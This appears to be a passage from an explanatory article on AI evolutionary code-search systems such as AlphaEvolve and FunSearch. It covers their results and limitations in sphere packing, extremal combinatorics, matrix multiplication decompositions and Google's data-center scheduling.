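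Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of balls and scored how much they overlapped. Each pair of radius-1 balls whose centers are a distance d < 2 apart adds a penalty of 2 − d. Rounding errors usually keep the total from reaching exactly zero, but once it falls below about 10⁻²⁰, a short mathematical argument proves that an arrangement with no overlap exists close by. Counting balls would have been a poor score, because nearly every attempt at 593 fails and the count would not show which failures came close.

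This record has been beaten too. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions to open problems, see the best ones so far and discuss them. One agent took another's almost valid arrangement of 594 balls and replaced the overlap penalty with a smoother function that is easier to minimize, which cut the remaining error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It then noticed that most of the products between the balls' coordinate vectors were almost whole numbers. Rounding the products to exact values gave an arrangement that the agent could prove valid.

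The same method led fairly easily to 600. All the arrangements from 594 to 600 shared a core of 496 vectors, so an agent searched a larger set of algebraic coordinates for others with a similar structure and found one with 604 vectors. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still gave the figure as 604 in late September.

Results in other dimensions were mixed. *GigaEvo* (2025), an open-source evolutionary system, easily matched the known arrangement of 840 balls in twelve dimensions but did not beat it. *Structure of kissing arrangements in ℝ¹²* (2026) then reported an arrangement of 841. It also reports an attempt at 842 that falls just short, because the largest inner product between two directions is 0.5009 and the limit is 0.5. Yang and colleagues used Qiushi Engine, a system of cooperating AI agents, to raise the lower bounds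 in 19 dimensions between 25 and 55. Some bounds rose by thousands, but the bound in dimension 25 rose by only one, from 197,579 to 197,580.

### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner extended the list to 67 problems and reported failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve again rediscovered the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short of it in some.

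| Problem | Better is | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Best by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 592 | 593 | 604 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | 1.50286 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.88922 | 0.961 | 0.9626 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.4581 | 1.4557 | 1.4523 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380868 |
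| Difference bases | lower | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | 2.6390 |

The minimum overlap problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two halves so that no difference between a number in one half and a number in the other comes up too often. AlphaEvolve improved the known bound by less than a thousandth of a percent.

The second autocorrelation problem is the big exception. It involves blending a non-negative function with a copy of itself and asks how close the resulting curve can come to a flat-topped block, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A quick first experiment with AlphaEvolve raised the best score from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li then independently reached 0.9016 with gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a function in the direction that improves its score fastest. After seeing this result, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. It also found gradient methods, added other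 techniques and reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps, closing about two-thirds of the gap between the original record and 1.

A difference base is like a ruler with few marks. Marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6, for example, measure every whole length from 1 to 6. The score is the square of the number of marks divided by the longest length, here 16/6, or about 2.67. The old record used 128 marks to measure every length up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat it unaided, but succeeded after the researchers supplied code for Singer difference sets, a classical construction from algebra.

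AlphaEvolve also did better when it needed to find only one good object than when it had to write a program that worked for every size. In the Kakeya needle problem, the task is to arrange thin triangles pointing in different directions so that together they cover as little area as possible. For a fixed number of triangles, AlphaEvolve beat a well-known construction by Uri Keich in 5 to 10 rounds of evolution, which took one to two hours. When it had to write one program for any number of triangles, its early programs fell behind Keich's construction as the number grew. Its programs became competitive only after a prompt suggested starting from Keich's idea, and even then the area jumped whenever the number of triangles passed a power of two. Further prompting reduced the jumps.

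In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), mathematicians used FunSearch to look for special pairs of permutations. The paper reports the same difficulty, that programs evolved for particular cases tend not to work well on further ones.

Most of AlphaEvolve's values on these problems were soon beaten. Bianchi and colleagues put 15 problems from the AlphaEvolve list on EinsteinArena in March 2026, and by May, agents had set new records on 11 of them. Some of these differ from the previous record only in the seventh decimal place. The four problems without a new record were difference bases, a circle packing, a problem about spreading 282 repelling charges over a sphere and one about avoiding small triangles.

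When results are this close, rounding alone can make one look better than another. *GigaEvo* reports packing 26 circles into a square with radii that sum to 2.636, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.635. But Bianchi and colleagues list AlphaEvolve's best as 2.635983, which also rounds to 2.636.

### A pattern, a proof and a formal check

The study's most complete result came from a problem related to the needle problem. This problem uses whole numbers that wrap around at a prime p, as the numbers in the cap set problem wrapped around at 3. A Kakeya set here contains a full line in every direction, and the aim is to find one with as few points as possible.

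Georgiev and colleagues wanted a construction for infinitely many primes, so they used generalizer mode and scored each program on many large ones. In three dimensions AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, this is 697 of the 2,197 points in the space. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms, followed by an unspecified error that could grow in proportion to p. AlphaEvolve's improvement was to the smallest part of the formula.

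To prove the pattern for all such primes, the researchers gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived the formula and wrote a proof. The researchers checked the formula against the true size of the set for several primes. AlphaProof, a third Google system, then translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Because these later steps established whether the pattern was true, AlphaEvolve's evaluator only had to identify a promising one.

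This chain of systems worked only in the simplest case. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, a much more advanced subject, and AlphaProof couldn't formalize it. There was also no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the researchers checked the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. The four-dimensional set matched a published construction except in one three-dimensional slice, and was similar even there. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve that paper. They think a person could have found the set by trial and error, but only with a lot of time.

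Researchers beat the previous record bound for Nikodym sets by reworking a construction from AlphaEvolve. In a Nikodym set, every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional construction used complicated curved surfaces, which Deep Think had difficulty analyzing. The researchers replaced these surfaces with simpler ones and added a probabilistic argument, which gave a better bound than AlphaEvolve's. Tao wrote up the result in a separate paper. Another AlphaEvolve construction, for the arithmetic Kakeya problem, led to a second paper by Tao.

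### Ramsey numbers, Zarankiewicz numbers and limits on algorithms

The Ramsey number R(s,t) is the smallest number of points at which every graph must contain either s points all joined together or t points with no edges among them. R(3,3) is 6 because the five-point ring from the triangle example contains neither a triangle nor three points with no edges among them, while every graph on six points contains at least one of the two. A single graph that avoids both structures proves a lower bound, but proving an upper bound requires covering every graph of a given size, so evolutionary code search can directly help only with lower bounds.

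In 2026 Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to improve the lower bounds on seven Ramsey numbers. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, borrowed that team's scoring method for a related problem, using the open-source OpenEvolve instead. The Zarankiewicz number in this problem is the largest number of 1s that a grid of 0s and 1s with m rows and n columns can contain without any three rows and three columns crossing in nine 1s.

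Every program in this search returns two grids. The first must obey the rule, and its score is its number of 1s, doubled if that number equals the record and quadrupled if it beats the record. The second may break the rule, and it earns a small bonus if it does so less often than a random grid with the same number of 1s. A program can therefore get some credit for a promising grid that isn't valid yet.

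For three grid sizes, the count reached an upper bound that others had already proved, which settles the exact value. An 11 by 21 grid can hold 116 ones, an 11 by 22 grid 121 and a 12 by 22 grid 132. Bhan and colleagues also give lower bounds for 41 other sizes, at a cost of $15 to $30 per size. These bounds are weaker evidence of discovery because, as far as the researchers know, nobody had published explicit lower bounds for these sizes, so there was no record to beat. When they tested the method on seven sizes with known answers, it reached the best possible value in only four, so some of the 41 bounds are probably below the best possible value too. Of the seven programs that reached a best possible value, two do little more than print a stored grid, so reading them doesn't explain why the grid works.

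Finite objects can also help prove limits on what algorithms can do. The metric traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for solving it would yield one for every problem in the class NP. Computer scientists have proved that even getting very close to the shortest trip is NP-hard. Their proofs use gadgets, small networks that translate pieces of a known hard problem into pieces of a road map, and better gadgets give stronger theorems.

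Georgiev and colleagues cite work by Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, who used AlphaEvolve to find such gadgets for the traveling salesman problem and for dividing a network into groups with as many links as possible between them. The new traveling salesman gadget raised the limit from 117/116 to 111/110. It is now known to be NP-hard to guarantee a trip within about 0.91% of the shortest, while the earlier theorem proved this only up to 0.86%. The change is again small, but the theorem applies to every efficient algorithm. The search only had to find one small network, and people had to prove that a valid gadget implies the theorem.

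### How much are these records worth?

Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics, but that nobody had taken the time to find by combining standard ideas in the right way. They do not recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight. FunSearch's 512-point cap set fits the first description well, because Holden has since derived it from the Hill cap with a single rule.

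The four people who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems across several fields see scale as its main advantage, since setting up a problem took them at most a few hours on average. They accept that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. But after AlphaEvolve's result on the first autocorrelation inequality, the mathematician Damek Davis tried a thorough range of other optimization methods and found nothing better. Later AI systems improved on the result by 0.0003.

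Adding one ball to a kissing-number record also shows less about a method when the old record was weak than when many people had tried for decades to improve it. In HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, an article from a Finnish computing institute, Ganzhinov called the eleven-dimensional bound "still quite weak" and expected it to go well past 600. Ganzhinov had found that bound, 592, by looking only at highly symmetric arrangements, and the later jump to 604 suggests that this assessment was right.

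*The Endless Exam* (2026), a test for AI systems built from construction problems, measures how much of the gap between the published record and the proven limit a solution closes. By that measure, raising the lower bound on the kissing number in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593 closed about 0.4% of the gap, and raising it to 604 closed about 4%. The gap is also wide for cap sets in ten dimensions, where the largest known set has 2,432 points and the proven limit is 5,619.

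Measures like these don't capture why a construction works, which is often what mathematicians value most. The admissible sets are the best case, because people found a symmetry in the code and used it to improve the results further. At the other extreme, the 50,000-step function for the second autocorrelation inequality scores well but is so irregular that Georgiev and colleagues had trouble even plotting it.

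AI systems now also settle questions that no single construction can answer. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 mathematical problems that were still open at the start of 2026 and had a solution by the end of September. For 55 of them, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics. One of the 110 is Sendov's conjecture, which concerns all polynomials of a certain kind. It was also on the list of 67, where AlphaEvolve could search for extreme examples but could not prove that no counterexample exists. Yao and colleagues were able to check 85 of the solutions by computer. Of these, 75 are full proofs in Lean, and only 10 rest on an explicit object, such as a counterexample, that an evolutionary code search could in principle have produced.

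## What did it find in matrix multiplication?

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply two of them, a computer pairs each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies the paired entries and adds up the results. If A and B are 2-by-2 matrices and a₁₂ is the entry in row 1 and column 2 of A, then the top right entry of the product is

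c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

The ordinary method takes two multiplications for each of the four entries in the product of two 2-by-2 matrices, or 8 in total. For n-by-n matrices, it takes n³, which is 64 for n = 4 and about a billion for n = 1,024.

### Strassen's seven multiplications

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with only 7 multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write them out as follows:

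- m₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- m₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

The entries of the product are then c₁₁ = m₅ + m₄ − m₂ + m₆, c₁₂ = m₁ + m₂, c₂₁ = m₃ + m₆ and c₂₂ = m₅ + m₇ + m₁ − m₃. In c₁₂, the unwanted term a₁₁b₂₂ cancels because it has a minus sign in m₁ and a plus sign in m₂.

Strassen's method takes 18 additions and subtractions, and the ordinary one takes 4. Saving one multiplication isn't worth 14 more additions when the entries are single numbers, but the entries can themselves be matrices. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix splits into four 500-by-500 blocks. Adding two blocks takes 250,000 additions, while multiplying them the ordinary way takes 125 million multiplications. Saving one block multiplication therefore saves far more work than 14 more block additions add, which is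 why researchers count multiplications.

The seven block multiplications can use the same trick on smaller blocks, and so on. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams as saying that a fast algorithm for small matrices also gives a fast one for large matrices. Each halving of the block size raises the number of multiplications by a factor of 7 instead of 8, so the total grows like n^2.807 (the exponent is log₂ 7) instead of n³. For 4-by-4 matrices, two rounds take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

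### From a method to a table of numbers

A three-dimensional table, which mathematicians call a tensor, can record which products of entries from A and B belong in each entry of the answer, C. Its three directions list the entries of A, B and C. For 2-by-2 matrices, that makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells. A cell holds 1 if the product of its entries from A and B belongs in its entry of C, and 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 cells hold a 1.

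Each of Strassen's multiplications has its own simple table, built from three lists of weights. For m₁, the only non-zero weight on A is 1 for a₁₁. The weights on B are 1 for b₁₂ and −1 for b₂₂, and the weights on C are 1 for c₁₂ and 1 for c₂₂, because m₁ is added to both. Multiplying the three weights for each cell gives four non-zero cells. Only one of them, a₁₁b₁₂ in c₁₂, belongs in the matrix product. Adding the tables of the other multiplications cancels the other three.

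A method is correct exactly when its tables add up to the target table in every cell. Finding a method with fewer multiplications therefore means splitting the target into fewer simple tables, and the smallest possible number of tables is called the tensor's rank. For 4-by-4 matrices, the target has 4,096 cells, and a method with 48 multiplications has 2,304 weights to choose. A computer can check a set of weights almost instantly, but finding a correct set is hard. Even for 3-by-3 matrices, nobody knows the smallest number of multiplications, and the best known is 23, from 1976.

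Google DeepMind's earlier system, AlphaTensor, published in 2022, searched for decompositions with reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward. It found a 4-by-4 method with 47 multiplications, but the method works only in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, the record stayed at 49.

### An evolved optimizer

AlphaTensor was built for this one task. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a general system, to evolve a program that searches for the weights, instead of having AlphaEvolve write them directly.

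The starting program was a standard numerical optimizer. It fills the lists with random numbers, measures how far the resulting table is from the target, and repeatedly adjusts every number to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each candidate on several matrix sizes with many random seeds. For each size, it recorded the lowest number of multiplications the program reached and the share of seeds that reached it. The share matters because the count rarely changes. A program that reaches 49 from half of its seeds is probably closer to reaching 48 than one that reaches 49 once in a hundred tries, so the evaluator can give it a higher score.

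An optimizer normally stops at numbers such as 0.4999998, which give a table that is almost right. The evaluator therefore rounds each number to the nearest integer or half-integer, then checks that the sums match the target exactly, so a solution that passes has no numerical error. The prompt also included an instruction, in plain English, for the language model to aim for solutions close to such values.

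Novikov and colleagues show the changes behind one improved optimizer, which took 15 mutations. The new program

- starts from smaller random numbers and adds noise that fades during the run;
- occasionally replaces some of the numbers with random ones;
- penalizes very large numbers;
- pulls the numbers toward integers and half-integers, weakly at first and then more strongly.

Much of this is familiar machine learning practice, and the gain came from combining techniques in a way that suited this problem. The code isn't especially clean. For example, one penalty counts only whichever part of a complex number, real or imaginary, is closer to a half-integer, so 0.5 + 0.3i goes unpenalized even though 0.3 is not a half-integer. This didn't harm the result, because the evaluator checks the decompositions, not the optimizer's logic.

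Most of the records, including the 4-by-4 one, came from a simple starting program. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by first adding their own ideas to that program.

### Fourteen sizes

AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 sizes: by one multiplication for seven of them, by two for five and by three for two. For every combination of dimensions up to 5, it at least matched the best known method. The table gives six of the improvements and two ties. The last column is the exponent that the method gives when applied over and over, as 2.807 is for Strassen's. (For a rectangular size, this means first combining the method with two rotated copies of itself to get a square one.)

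| Matrices | Ordinary method | Best before | AlphaEvolve | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×4 by 4×5 | 40 | 33 | 32 | 2.819 |
| 3×4 by 4×6 | 72 | 56 | 54 | 2.798 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 84 | 66 | 63 | 2.805 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 64 | 49 | 48 | 2.792 |
| 4×4 by 4×8 | 128 | 98 | 96 | 2.822 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 120 | 93 | 90 | 2.820 |
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 27 | 23 | 23 | 2.854 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 125 | 93 | 93 | 2.816 |

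One of the 14 is not a separate discovery. A 4-by-8 matrix splits into two 4-by-4 halves, so 96 is just twice 48.

Of the 14 methods, only the three with 48, 54 and 63 multiplications have a lower exponent than Strassen's. A 2013 method by Alexey Smirnov, which Dumas and colleagues list, has a lower exponent than all three, about 2.774. It multiplies a 3-by-3 matrix by a 3-by-6 one with 40 multiplications. The 4-by-4 result is famous because the size is simple and the record had stood since 1969, even though Smirnov's method was already a better small building block.

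### What the 48th multiplication buys

Going from 49 to 48 multiplications saves about 2% each time the method is applied. A 1,024-by-1,024 matrix can be split into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks five times before only single numbers remain, because 4⁵ = 1,024. Five rounds take 48⁵ (about 255 million) multiplications, roughly 10% fewer than the 49⁵ (about 282 million) that Strassen's method takes.

AlphaEvolve's original method doesn't deliver this saving on real numbers, which most programs use. Its weights are complex numbers, which include multiples of i, the square root of −1, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. Dumas and colleagues removed this obstacle with a version that uses only fractions. It still needs 315 other operations for each 4-by-4 step, which are additions, subtractions and divisions or multiplications by powers of two. Two rounds of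 Strassen's method, as written above, need 198. With all the operations counted, the comparison for 1,024 rows looks quite different:

| Method, applied down to single numbers | Multiplications | All operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,074 million | 2,146 million |
| Strassen | 282 million | 1,971 million |
| 48 multiplications, only fractions | 255 million | 2,753 million |

So the method with the fewest multiplications requires the most operations in total. It makes more sense to stop splitting much earlier and multiply the remaining blocks the ordinary way. With a single 4-by-4 step and blocks of 256 rows, the new method needs about 1.6% fewer total operations than two rounds of Strassen's.

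Even that small gain may not make multiplication faster on a real machine. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) note in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* that fast methods are often slower in practice than the ordinary one. The intermediate sums take up memory, and moving them takes time. Dumas and colleagues say that an efficient implementation still requires an order of operations that keeps temporary storage small and uses the processor's cache well. AlphaEvolve did speed up matrix code on Google's chips, but it did so by changing how the chip divides up the work of an ordinary multiplication.

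### Other routes to 48 and below

Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed before AlphaEvolve, as Novikov and colleagues mention in a footnote, but they can't be applied recursively. Many use the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two, but a₁a₂ depends only on the row and b₁b₂ only on the column, so the computer can work out each product once and reuse it. With this trick alone, multiplying 4-by-4 matrices takes 48 multiplications. A refinement in *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) takes 46. The identity holds only if b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂, which is true of numbers but generally false for matrices. It therefore fails when the entries are blocks, so the method can't be applied recursively to lower the exponent.

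Igor Kaporin published an algorithm that multiplies complex 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications in November 2024, six months before the AlphaEvolve white paper. He also used numerical optimization. Novikov and colleagues' claim that AlphaEvolve was the first method to find such an algorithm therefore looks wrong.

The two methods are different, though, and AlphaEvolve's turned out to be more useful because it can be converted into one that uses only real numbers. The conversion uses a change of coordinates, which means multiplying the matrices by suitable fixed matrices before and after the calculation. This keeps the number of multiplications the same. The difficulty was finding fixed matrices that removed all the complex numbers at once, which Dumas and colleagues did for AlphaEvolve's method. Moran and colleagues later proved that no change of coordinates can do this for Kaporin's.

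The researchers used the method's symmetry to remove its complex numbers. The method's 48 terms fall into a family of 16 and a family of 32, and a group of symmetries generates each family from a single member. The researchers therefore only had to find a change that removed the complex numbers from two terms and from the four transformations that generate the group. The resulting method works in any number system that allows division by 2, which excludes the two-number arithmetic of AlphaTensor's method, where 2 equals 0.

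The same approach worked for the 63-multiplication method in the table, and the 96-multiplication method follows from the 4-by-4 one, so none of AlphaEvolve's 14 records needs complex numbers any more. The halves are harder to remove. Moran and colleagues proved that no change of coordinates turns AlphaEvolve's complex methods into ones with only whole-number weights.

Fast methods can also lose accuracy, because they add and subtract intermediate numbers that are much larger than the final answer, which magnifies rounding errors. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) gives another version with 48 multiplications that needs 355 other operations instead of 315. In the paper's tests on random matrices, it was more accurate than the earlier fast methods, including Strassen's, at nearly every size. But Strassen's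 method has a better guarantee under the most common way of bounding the error, so the ranking depends partly on how accuracy is measured.

Specialized methods also compete strongly with evolutionary code search. The record of 93 multiplications for 5-by-5 matrices, which AlphaEvolve only tied, came from a flip-graph search. This search starts from a known multiplication method and rearranges pairs of terms without changing their sum, so that two terms may eventually merge into one. Moran and colleagues also list searches with logic solvers, least-squares fitting and reinforcement learning.

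### The exponent for very large matrices

Theorists instead want to know ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, which is the smallest power of n that an algorithm's operation count can approach as n-by-n matrices grow without limit. Every recursive method for a fixed size gives an upper bound on ω, and the 4-by-4 method gives a bound of about 2.792. This did not improve the best known bound, because more abstract techniques had already lowered it to about 2.371. Many of those algorithms are faster only for astronomically large matrices.

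In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that the result came in two steps. The first was a proof on October 2 that ω is at most 9/4 over the complex numbers. Other researchers soon re-proved this bound and extended it to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, added an explicit algorithm.

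The second step, on November 24, was a 111-page proof that no algorithm can do better. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2, which is the lowest possible value because the answer alone has n² entries. The proof starts by assuming that a faster algorithm exists, then uses it to repeatedly compress a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem limits how small these networks can get. The repeated compression would break that limit, so the faster algorithm can't exist. OpenAI also formalized the value of the exponent in Lean.

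This is a different kind of result from the 14 records. An evaluator can confirm a 48-multiplication method by checking 4,096 sums, but showing that every possible algorithm needs at least a certain amount of work takes a proof, however many candidates the evaluator runs. Neither result speeds up today's computers, and neither implies the other.

The theorem also implies little about small matrices. A recursive 4-by-4 method with 22 multiplications would have an exponent of about 2.23, below 9/4, so at least 23 are necessary. The theorem does not determine whether 47 are enough for ordinary numbers.

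## What did it improve in data-center scheduling?

The textbook form of data-center scheduling is online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each in a bin before it sees the next. The bins all have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible. In a data center, the items are jobs and the bins are machines.

Most programs use one of two simple rules. First fit puts each item in the first bin with enough room. Best fit puts it in the fullest bin that still has room for it.

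A packing rule can do well on some sequences of items and badly on others, unlike a method for multiplying matrices, which is correct for all of them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore scored FunSearch's candidates on sample sequences and tested the winner on different ones. The search started from the best-fit rule and evolved a priority function, this time for bins instead of vectors.

The table shows how many bins each rule used beyond a lower bound, as a percentage of that bound. An online rule usually can't reach the bound, which assumes that all the items are known in advance. The benchmarks come from OR-Library, a public collection of test problems. For the simulated sets, the researchers drew item sizes from a Weibull distribution, which resembles the distribution of job sizes in many real scheduling problems. They evolved a separate rule for these sets.

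| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest benchmark (120 items) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Largest benchmark | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Simulated, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Simulated, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

A sequence in the smallest benchmark fills about 48 bins, so cutting the excess from 5.81% to 5.30% saves roughly one bin for every four sequences. The gap is much wider on the largest simulated set. If the lower bound there is 40,000 bins, best fit uses about 1,500 more and the evolved rule about 12 more.

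### Fill a bin only when the fit is tight

In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) analyzed the code of the benchmark rule. The items have sizes from 20 to 100, and each bin holds 150. The code is a chain of eleven conditions, but most never matter. If the item would leave some bin with at most 7 units free, the rule picks roughly the tightest such bin. Otherwise it picks the first bin that would have more than 21 units free.

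Suppose an item of size 50 arrives and the open bins have 65 and 90 units free. Best fit puts it in the first bin and leaves a gap of 15, which no later item can fill because none is smaller than 20. The evolved rule puts it in the second bin and leaves 40, so both bins can still take another item.

Keeping bins open helps only if enough items follow. Herrmann and Pallez found that the rule used about 2% fewer bins than best fit on sequences of 500 items, but that best fit did better on average on sequences of fewer than 90.

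They also dispute that this was a discovery. As far as they know, nobody had studied online packing for items that have a known minimum size, as these do, so FunSearch beat general-purpose rules on a problem that experts had not tried to solve. Once they understood the rule, they wrote a simpler one with two adjustable thresholds, which performed better and worked for many more kinds of items. They found the rule for the Weibull items much harder to read. One line subtracts the score of the adjacent bin from each bin's score, and they needed several experiments to work out what this did.

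*Beyond the Hype* (2025) takes five packing rules evolved with language models and tests them on larger and more varied sets of problems. According to Herrmann and Pallez's summary of the results, many of the rules work well only on problems similar to those they evolved on.

These are good objections to calling the rule a mathematical insight, but they matter less to a company with its own data centers. The company knows what its jobs look like and may be happy with a rule that works only for those jobs.

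### Stranded resources in Borg

The Borg system assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A job needs both processor time and memory, so a machine can run out of one while it still has plenty of the other. If all its memory is in use, for example, new jobs can't use its idle processors. Engineers call such leftovers stranded resources.

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes how Borg places a job. It finds the machines that could run the job, then scores them and picks one. An early scoring rule spread jobs across all machines, which left room for sudden demand but made it hard to place large jobs. Best fit packs machines tightly, which leaves no slack if a job needs more than its owner estimated. By 2015 Google was using a compromise that was designed to reduce stranded resources and packed jobs 3–5% more efficiently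 than best fit. Google's engineers had therefore already spent years on this problem before AlphaEvolve was applied to it.

Novikov and colleagues gave an early version of AlphaEvolve the scoring function then in production, and it arrived at this one:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. For a job that needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory, three machines would score as follows:

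| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Left after placing the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 processors, 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 2 processors, 4 GB |
| 2.5 processors, 16 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | −4.56 | 0.5 processors, 12 GB |
| 20 processors, 40 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 18 processors, 36 GB |

The rule picks the machine with the highest score, which is the third. The terms m/c and c/m add up to 2 when the job takes equal shares of both resources, and to more otherwise. They penalize the second machine, which would keep 12 GB of memory but only half a processor to use it with. The terms c and m favor machines with a lot of room.

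The penalty for bad proportions can outweigh everything else in the formula. If one share is four times the other, the machine scores below −4.25, whereas a machine with equal shares scores at least −4, the score it gets when the job would fill it completely. The rule therefore ranks a perfect fit below a well-proportioned machine with space to spare, while FunSearch's packing rule always chooses a perfect fit when one is available. Novikov and colleagues describe the formula as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, but they don't analyze why it works. Borg also has other scheduling objectives, so the machine with the best score on this formula doesn't always get the job.

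### From a simulator to the whole fleet

During the search, the evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centers. It replayed historical snapshots and measured how well each candidate rule assigned jobs to machines. Novikov and colleagues then tested the new rule on more recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the rule in production, so Google deployed it across its entire fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

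The evolved function only ranks machines that Borg has already checked can run the job, so a bad candidate could not have assigned a job to a machine unable to run it. The evaluator therefore only had to measure how good the placements were, not prove them valid. A bad candidate could still have wasted capacity. It might also have interrupted less important jobs more often, because Borg counts resources it can free by stopping them.

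Google could have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to score the machines instead. Novikov and colleagues say they preferred AlphaEvolve partly because its solution performed better, and partly because engineers can read a short formula, predict what it will do and debug it. They can also add it to the existing scheduler easily, whereas a neural network often needs special hardware.

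Outsiders can check the formula's arithmetic but not the 0.7%. Google has not published the simulator, the snapshots or the rule that the formula replaced. Novikov and colleagues also give no margin of error and don't explain how they measured the recovery. The mix of jobs changes over time, so comparing the fleet before and after the rollout could confuse that change with the rule's effect. Running both rules at the same time on similar groups of machines would separate the two. Anyone could test the formula on the month of Borg records from 2011 that Google has made public, but a poor result on such old jobs wouldn't show that the formula fails on today's.

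Even so, Google tried the rule on real machines and reported that the gain held up, which is stronger evidence than a simulator score alone.

### Eleven problems from systems research

Systems researchers study networks, databases and other computing infrastructure. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, tried evolutionary code search on 11 problems from this field, mostly with OpenEvolve. They estimate that more than a third of papers at leading systems conferences mainly contribute an algorithm for improving performance. Researchers can usually score such an algorithm by running it on recorded workloads, often in an existing simulator.

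| Problem | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting deadlines on cheap, interruptible cloud machines | best published rule | 7% higher savings on average |
| The same, with several cloud regions | the researchers' own baseline | 26% lower cost |
| Placing language models on processors | published method | 18.5% cheaper |
| Rebalancing a language model across processors | unpublished code from an AI lab | 5 times faster, equally balanced |
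| Reordering tables before a language model reads them | published method | about 3 times faster, similar quality |
| Copying data between clouds | published method | no gain |
| Compressing a model's weights | existing method | similar size, less accurate model |

Each search cost at most $20 and took between 40 minutes and 12 hours. These figures exclude the time researchers spent preparing the problem and the evaluator, which ranged from a few hours to a few days.

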